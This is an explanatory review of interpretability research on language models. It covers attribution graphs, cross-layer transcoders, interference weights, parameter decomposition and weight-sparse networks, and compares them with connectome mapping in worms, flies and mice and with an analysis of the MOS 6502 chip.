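*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Dallas prompt, using the CLT with 30 million latents. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths lead to latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with something closer to memory.

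The researchers then tested this account on the original model by pushing groups of latents to negative multiples of their normal strength.

| Latents suppressed | Effect on other latents | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" weaken; "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken; Texas barely changes | |
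| "Say a capital" | | Words that aren't capitals |

In a further test, they found the California latents that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is the most convincing result because the graph predicted a specific new answer. The effects on other latents are weaker evidence, and some were bound to occur. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, and with attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one latent on another up to that layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether the effects further along the chain also occur. Setting latents to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so the researchers had to use negative strengths, which suggests that the latents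 capture only part of the mechanism.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define the replacement score as the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through latents. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

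Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from a Texas latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 70% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while completeness is between 0.7 and 0.8. The gap is wider for longer chains. If errors supply 10% of the input at each of five steps, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is only about 0.59.

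For one prompt from a patent office text, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for a CLT with 10 million latents. Separate transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.37 and 0.78. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. Their best design, which picks the 360 strongest latents for each token from all layers together, scored 0.617 and 0.902, so more than a third of the influence on the answer still came from error nodes.

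A higher replacement score doesn't always mean a better imitation of the model. In the same comparison, the CLT with the worst reconstruction came second on this score because it used 452 latents per token. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), which covers work by several laboratories, reports a similar result. After further training GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions, the match improved but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

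Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs with the effects of removing latents one at a time. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but became less similar over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of links than for long ones.

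The method fails on some prompts. In one example, a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and add the missing latents manually.

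### Why the model attended where it did

Freezing attention makes the links linear, but the graph then leaves out why the model attended where it did. For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and then breaks off in the next sentence, just after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues it with "Sally". The original graph shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that word. Similarly, when Haiku chooses the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph shows only that it answers "B" because it attended to option B.

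Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to fill this gap. An attention head scores each earlier token by combining the current token's vector x_q, called the query side, with the earlier token's vector x_k, called the key side:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

If each vector is a sum of latents, the score splits into one term for every pair:

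f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W d_j)

Here f_i and g_j are the strengths of one latent on each side, and d_i and d_j are their directions. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the product for the directions is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Biases and reconstruction errors add further terms. With 100 active latents on each side, one head has 10,000 latent pairs for each pair of tokens, so the researchers look at the largest contributions.

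In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already passed the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the "Sally" token. When the researchers suppressed the latents for aunts' and uncles' names in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" latents. Because of error nodes, the researchers could not fully trace how the model identified the correct option.

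The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer to break the routes into single steps. As a result, the links through MLP blocks are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders. The method also explains a token's attention score but doesn't fully explain how much attention the token receives, because that depends on the scores of all the other tokens too.

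Others have tried to replace the attention computation itself. *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* describes training one transcoder for queries and another for keys. Both read the residual stream, and they are trained together to reproduce the original attention pattern. The research group OpenMOSS uses a sparse replacement for attention blocks alongside its transcoders. Neuronpedia can now produce these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes.

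Two other approaches don't need a replacement for attention. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trains the model further so that its attention connects fewer tokens, while trying to preserve its performance. Tassis and Crovella (2026) look for the few directions in the original model's vectors that cause a head to attend to a token and can extract a circuit from a single run.

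### One example of a general method

An attribution graph shows how a model handled one prompt, which may be a small part of what the model can do. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. Some latents in the graph work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit.

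Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. *The Circuits Research Landscape* notes that the graphs don't recover this structure. A transcoder can give the right output for each sum while splitting the helix into separate features, much as SAEs split the circle of weekdays.

Goodfire's replication shows how much the results can depend on the chosen prompt. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. In the CLT graph, the latent with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promoted high numbers in much the same way for every starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another influential latent affected the answer only for starting years between 1706 and 1714.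 The researchers had chosen these latents from a single prompt, so the model's general preference for later years may depend on many others that they didn't examine.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Merging the Copenhagen latents made the graph shorter, but it may also have removed a real interaction. In the graph from separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then strengthened each other. The CLT graph didn't show this. If the original model works this way, the CLT gets the right answer through different steps from the model's.

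*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lange and colleagues, argues that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. The researchers built a small model by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model has two MLP blocks:

1. The first has four neurons: ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), and the same pair for c and d. If a and b differ, exactly one of their two neurons outputs 1. If they are equal, both output 0.
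2. The second has one neuron, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both XORs are true.

When Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on this model, it reproduced every output perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Four first-layer latents each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. A graph of this CLT would suggest that the answer doesn't depend on the intermediate results. But it does in the real model, where removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Separate transcoders recovered both steps, since their first-layer latents can't write the second layer's output.

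The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Concatenated, these vectors have a length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents of the same strength would have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when one latent writes to all four layers. TopK CLTs limit only the number of active latents, so a latent can write to extra layers without any penalty.

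The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, so a CLT can easily memorize them. A language model has far too many for a lookup table, which may force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps. The evidence from real models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the active latents of separate transcoders were distributed fairly evenly across layers.

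The researchers also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B reciting the MIT software licence, where it predicted "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph from separate transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs working together with latents for "sell" and related words. Suppressing the verb latents changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these latents and made the prediction look like pure memorization. The experiments are good evidence that the CLT missed something the model uses, but nobody knows the model's full circuit for this text.

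Other CLTs are less concentrated in the first layers. The one that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B used the most latents in layer 16 of 36, about 14 per token. It used fewer than one per token in the last layer, where latents from earlier layers supplied part of the reconstructed output. This low count fits the incentive Lange and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that the CLT skipped any real steps.

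*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) raises a broader concern that circuits built from learned latents may partly reflect the researchers' choice of units. It instead trains new models in which most weights are zero, so that people can follow the original computation directly. For existing models, Lange and colleagues suggest blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if both layers only strengthen the same feature, but fail if the later layer needs an intermediate result from the earlier one.

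## Links between features that hold on every input

An attribution graph covers one prompt. It might show that a latent for Polish surnames activated a later latent, but not whether a latent for English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish one sometimes fires while the later latent stays off. Dunefsky and colleagues use this example to argue for studying links that don't depend on the input. A complete inventory needs such links because nobody can draw a graph for every possible prompt.

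### Virtual weights

With transcoders, one latent's direct effect on another is its strength times a dot product that depends only on the weights. Researchers call this dot product the virtual weight:

V = d_s · e_t

Here d_s is the direction that the earlier latent s writes to the residual stream, and e_t is the direction that the later latent t reads from it.

Suppose a Dallas latent writes the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) to a three-dimensional stream, and a Texas latent reads from it with the vector (1, 2, 0.5). The virtual weight between them is 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. In a cross-layer transcoder, d_s is the sum of the vectors that the earlier latent writes before the later one reads.

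Attention also links latents at different tokens. Each head transforms the information it moves in a fixed way, so it adds another virtual weight for the same pair of latents. But how much the head attends to the earlier token depends on the prompt.

Even the direct links are very numerous. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which make 325 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. With 16,384 latents per layer, each pair has about 268 million possible links. The total is about 87 billion, more than thirty times the number of weights in the model. For the 30 million latents of the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, the total would be in the hundreds of trillions.

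### Working out what a latent does from its links

Some of these links are easy to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent seems to respond to Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

They also tried to interpret randomly chosen latents in the ninth layer without seeing any text that activates them. One latent received input from earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years around 1970 and opening parentheses. The researchers guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations. They then looked at its strongest examples and found semicolons in passages such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

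This was a fair test of the guess, but it didn't rely on virtual weights alone. The researchers also traced which latents were active on particular prompts, with the words hidden, and used this to choose which links to examine. They trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but these case studies all use GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million.

### Links that overlapping directions create

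A list of all the virtual weights would contain many that mean nothing. In the example above, suppose a latent for semicolons writes (0, 0.6, −0.8). Its virtual weight to the Texas latent is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, nearly as large as the one from Dallas. Semicolons have nothing to do with Texas, but the link exists because the model has more features than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Researchers call such links interference weights.

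Chance alone would produce many of these links. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, like that of Gemma 2 2B, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.02, positive or negative. A latent in the last layer has about 410,000 latents before it. If all their directions were random, about 26 of them would have links to it at least four times the typical size. The model can tolerate these chance links because only a few latents are active on any token, but a chart of the whole network includes all of them at once.

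*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions. In the earlier example of three features stored as arrows in two dimensions, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own readout and −0.5 to each of the other two readouts.

- **Difference from the ideal.** A network with a dimension for each feature would have weights of 1 and 0. The interference is whatever the real weights add to these, which here means the six weights of −0.5.
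- **Effect on the loss.** A weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. If each feature is present 1% of the time, removing one weight of −0.5 lowers the average squared error by about 0.000025. Removing a weight of 1 raises it by about 0.01, roughly 400 times as much.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a useful link has a weight of 0.7, but its ideal weight is 1. By the first definition, the link contains −0.3 of interference. By the second, the whole link is real, because removing it would make the network worse.

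Olah and colleagues trained a small network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained another from a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. They then gave a network a harder task, in which features had to activate other features through a narrow layer. The useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. The base64 latent in the 2023 study of a one-layer language model shows the same overlap.

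Neither definition is practical for a large model. For n latents, the first requires training a table of roughly n² weights, and the second requires measuring the loss after removing each of them in turn. Olah and colleagues worry that transcoders will eventually need billions of latents. They describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in its claims, but a study of a real language model has since supported its main idea.

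### A harmful link in a trained model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, plus an error term, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

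The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This link can only make predictions worse. Both ends of the link are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained dictionary can't explain this weight.

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, this is

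effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. Suppose the source has strength 1 whenever it is present. A weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 then scores about 0.0008, while a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.42. A large weight can have almost no effect if other parts of the model have already made the token very unlikely.

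By this measure, the link from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the strongest links from "IN". The most effective link is to "T", followed by "E", both sensible continuations in capitalized text.

The size of a virtual weight is sometimes a good guide to whether a link is helpful. The largest weights from a latent for Chinese text form helpful links to pieces of Chinese characters. For a latent that responds to the ends of French words, however, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness instead moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful links remain among the helpful ones.

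The researchers also removed the least effective weights from the whole model and measured the loss on new text. The loss was 3.38 before they removed any weights.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Most of the links can be removed with little damage to the predictions, but the rest still far outnumber the original model's parameters. Keeping only 1% of the links would bring their number close to the parameter count, but it damages the predictions badly.

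A better way of choosing weights might help somewhat. From a random sample of 7,765 weights, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the links account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That would still be about 8 million links for a one-layer model. They had to average over a billion tokens to measure each weight in the sample, and removing many weights together may do more damage than one would expect from their individual scores. They think the bigger problem is the choice of units. If the model handles tokens in groups, such as parts of speech, a chart with those groups as units might need far fewer links than one that connects individual tokens.

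### Correcting for which latents fire together

In larger models, researchers have looked for a sign of interference that takes less computation to find. If two latents never fire on the same token, a positive direct link between them probably never matters. Turner and colleagues report that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku are unused in this sense across millions of tokens. A check of 1,000 latents' links in Anthropic's 18-layer research model, over about 150 million tokens, gave a similar result. Even among the largest millionth of the weights, a significant share of the positive ones joined latents that never fired together.

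This is suggestive, but some of those pairs might fire together in text outside the sample. A strong negative link is a special case, because it may be why the two latents never fire together.

The usual correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the latents are active together:

corrected weight = V × average of (a_s if t is active, otherwise 0)

The average is over all tokens in a large body of text, and a_s is the earlier latent's strength. Suppose the Dallas and Texas latents fire together on one token in 10,000, and the Dallas latent's average strength on those tokens is 4. The corrected weight is 1 × 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004. If the semicolon latent never fires on the same token as the Texas latent, its corrected weight is 0, although its virtual weight was 0.8. Another version gives more weight to tokens on which the later latent is strongly active.

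The correction can make a chart much easier to read. In the 18-layer model, one latent promotes the names of games. Before the correction, many of its largest virtual weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. After the correction, many more of its top links made sense.

However, the corrected links no longer hold on every input. They describe average behaviour on a particular collection of text and would differ for another collection. A link that matters only for a rare kind of request gets almost the same score as one that never matters. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, the correction hides links needed to study those failures.

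It also handles suppression badly. When one latent reliably switches another off, the two never fire together, so the corrected weight is zero even if the link is essential. Some tiny virtual weights also get high scores because their latents fire together so often. Those scores mostly reflect which topics occur together in text rather than how the network connects the latents.

Researchers can avoid some of this by mapping only one subject. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 latents are prominent on sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the virtual weights among these latents are interpretable without correction. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed latents for answers ending in 5. These links cover every such sum, not just 36 + 59, but they don't show what the same latents do on other inputs.

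It may also be possible to prevent interference while training the transcoder. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an early attempt in which each latent can depend on only a few earlier ones. The latents and links often appear interpretable, but allowing fewer links makes the reconstruction worse.

### Splitting the weights into components

All these charts describe a transcoder's imitation of the network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into components. These are meant to add up to the original weights, with the network needing only a few of the components on any one input.

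The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of memory. The method also kept a preset number of components active in each batch of examples, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced this preset number with a learned estimate of which components matter on each input. It also made the components much smaller by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents.

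A rank-one matrix reads from a single direction v and writes to a single direction u. For an input x, its output is u multiplied by v · x. If v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the input (2, 5) gives the output (0, 6). Each subcomponent is part of the original weights, so this rule is the same for every input.

The latest version comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier work had applied the stochastic method to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. The new decomposition covers about 28 million of the model's parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. It allowed for 38,912 subcomponents and ended up using about 10,000. Each token needs 205 of them on average.

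Bushnaq and colleagues changed the test for whether the model needs a subcomponent. During training, they search for the combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal changes the output most. Suppose two subcomponents push an output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing just one changes the output, but removing both does not, so both would seem unnecessary if they were only removed together. The search makes the method more likely to count both as necessary.

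The method also works on attention blocks, which transcoders leave out. Many subcomponents there span several attention heads. For example, two of them work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers could also edit the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

The decomposition is less accurate when it uses only the subcomponents it marks as necessary. The last column in this table shows how far through training the original model was when its loss matched the decomposition's.

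| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

A longer search for damaging removals also breaks the model. Its predictions still partly resemble the original model's after 20 steps, but have almost nothing in common with them after 160. This suggests that some of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents matter in certain combinations, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

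In their announcement, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) narrates, Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, which would be a large jump from 67 million parameters. Moving to larger models wouldn't remove the problem of interference. The link between subcomponents in different layers is again a dot product between what one writes and what the other reads, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference weights there. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have traced these links mainly on particular prompts.

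### Training networks with few connections

The alternative is to train a network with few links from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates often have a meaning, unlike those in an ordinary model, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

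The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do it. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers think someone could have found it without starting from the task.

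Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, because they hadn't used these inputs to find it. But the parts they studied have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without knowing the task.

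Later work looked at individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. The ordinary models included Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. The OpenAI researchers have not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret, and they don't expect the method to produce a model as capable as the leading ones.

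Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing one. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

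Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Jacob Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and interpretable without being faithful to what the model computes.

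## The comparison with maps of the brain's wiring

A complete map of a language model's features and the links between them would resemble a connectome, the wiring map that biologists have made for a few nervous systems. Their experience gives some idea of what a map of a model could explain.

### What biologists have mapped

To make a connectome, biologists photograph thin slices of a preserved nervous system with an electron microscope. They then trace each neuron from slice to slice and mark its synapses, the points where neurons pass signals to one another. They published the first connectome in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and did not complete another for an adult animal until 2024.

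| Nervous system | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole | 1986 | 302 | About 10,000 |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Mouse, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | 500 million |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 125 million |

Software does most of the tracing, but people have to correct it. Research groups, paid teams and volunteers around the world helped correct the female fly's map, described in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) estimates that correcting the male fly's map took 44 person-years. *Cell* published the final version of that paper in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male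 central nervous system connectome*. The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

Even these maps have large gaps. Software detected about 312 million connections in the male fly, but only 40.1% of them have a checked neuron at both ends. These are presumably the 125 million connections that *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports. The female map similarly assigns 54.5 million of about 130 million detected synapses. If synapses go missing at random, strong links almost always stay on the map. When each synapse has a 40% chance of being on the map, a link of 20 synapses disappears entirely about once in 27,000 cases, while a link of one synapse disappears 60% of the time.

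The mouse map covers only a small piece of brain, but it also includes neural activity. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons as an example of an impossible request. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came fairly close to meeting it in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 sections and spent six months imaging them. People have checked only some of the neurons, so the wiring is still far from exact.

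### What a wiring map can predict

The best evidence that a connectome can explain behaviour comes from work on feeding in flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates more than 125,000 neurons of the female brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the number of synapses, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. The researchers chose only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and took the other physical constants from earlier work.

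Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fire in every run. With the connection strengths shuffled, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then tested 106 types of neuron in live flies, using light to switch on one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right for 101 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no" would have been right for 92, so the overall accuracy is less impressive than the 10 correct predictions out of 11.

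Vision depends on the properties of cells and synapses as well as their wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the measured connections of 64 cell types, but 734 properties of the cells and synapses were unknown. They set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity. Taken together, the best versions of the network correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker.

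The researchers removed one source of information at a time to see what made the predictions succeed. With the full wiring and random values for the unknown properties, the network still predicted the brightness preferences well, but not which cells detect motion in a particular direction. When they trained it on the task but gave it only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, its predictions were poor. Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring and a good guess about the circuit's function.

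Researchers can also make predictions from a wiring diagram. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that six fly cell types help detect the orientation of shapes. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly guessed from virtual weights that a latent fires on semicolons in citations. They could check their guess immediately by looking at the text, whereas testing Seung's prediction requires new experiments on flies.

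### Why the worm's map did not explain its behaviour

The worm's map is forty years old and small enough to draw on a large sheet of paper, yet nobody can predict the worm's behaviour from it. A connection on such a map shows that one neuron can affect another, but not whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory, how strong it is, or how fast. A circuit with ten connections has 1,024 possible combinations of excitation and inhibition, and these versions can behave very differently.

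Some influences on neurons don't appear as synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues list neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how neurons respond, among the factors that wiring maps leave out. They also point out that circuits with the same connections can function differently. Shiu and colleagues found a probable case in the fly, where their model failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea matters for feeding. They blocked a gene that neurons need to process certain signalling chemicals, only in Usnea cells, and this had the same effect as silencing the cells.

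The worm's wiring has still been useful. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a mathematical analysis of it recovered several known circuits, and other researchers have used it to constrain models fitted to recorded activity. Similarly, the fly models did well because their builders added transmitter predictions or a task to the wiring, and chose circuits whose inputs and outputs biologists already knew.

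A map of one animal's wiring may also be inaccurate for another animal. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports that connection strengths were surprisingly variable within and between flies, although the strongest connections were largely stable.

### Brains and artificial networks side by side

The information missing from the worm map is available for an artificial network. Anyone with the model's files can read every weight, including its sign, and record every activation.

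| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Cells with visible boundaries | Neurons, latents or other units, depending on the researcher |
| Wiring | Traced from images, with errors and gaps | Exact |
| Activity | Recorded from some cells, often in a different animal | Exact, for any input |
| Experiments | Limited by the available tools | Possible on any number in the model |
| Repeating a trial | Never quite the same | Identical if the settings are the same |

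In this sense every language model comes with a connectome of its neurons and weights, more accurate than any that biologists have made. But people have not agreed on which units they should use to describe the model.

Biologists have to decide which cells count as the same type, even though they don't have to argue about where a cell ends. These decisions seem to be converging. When researchers matched a new map of the female fly's brain to an older partial map, they had to revise more than 44% of the cell types. When Berg and colleagues matched the male fly's neurons to the female map, they revised about 4% of the neurons. They found a matching type in earlier maps for 97.5% of the male's neurons.

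Dictionaries have not reached this level of agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on the same Llama model shared only 30% of their latents. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a fly cell type contains about 14 neurons on average and biologists define a match differently. Still, one would expect two dictionaries of the same model to agree better than two different flies do.

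Biologists also can't tell what each unit means just because the units are clear. Cells in the prefrontal cortex can respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, much like polysemantic neurons. A wiring map lists such a cell correctly but doesn't help biologists interpret it.

A brain's connections change little within a few seconds, whereas a transformer's attention blocks compute separately for each prompt which tokens exchange information. Even exact weights therefore don't give a fixed diagram of the paths between tokens.

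### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

A computer chip is a better test of what complete data can achieve, because researchers can have complete data about it and already know how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it perfectly. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) and analysed it as neuroscientists analyse brains.

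They began by removing one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not all. Some of these perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need, though a researcher might mistake them for "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

The chip's activity was just as misleading. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them directly controls brightness. The researchers also tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the result of a calculation, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

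Another analysis, which resembles a sparse autoencoder, approximated the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns, each with a strength that is never negative. Some of the patterns followed real signals, including the chip's clock and the switch between reading and writing memory. These patterns are meaningful, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers. Six is very few for 3,510 transistors, so a dictionary of thousands of patterns might have captured much more.

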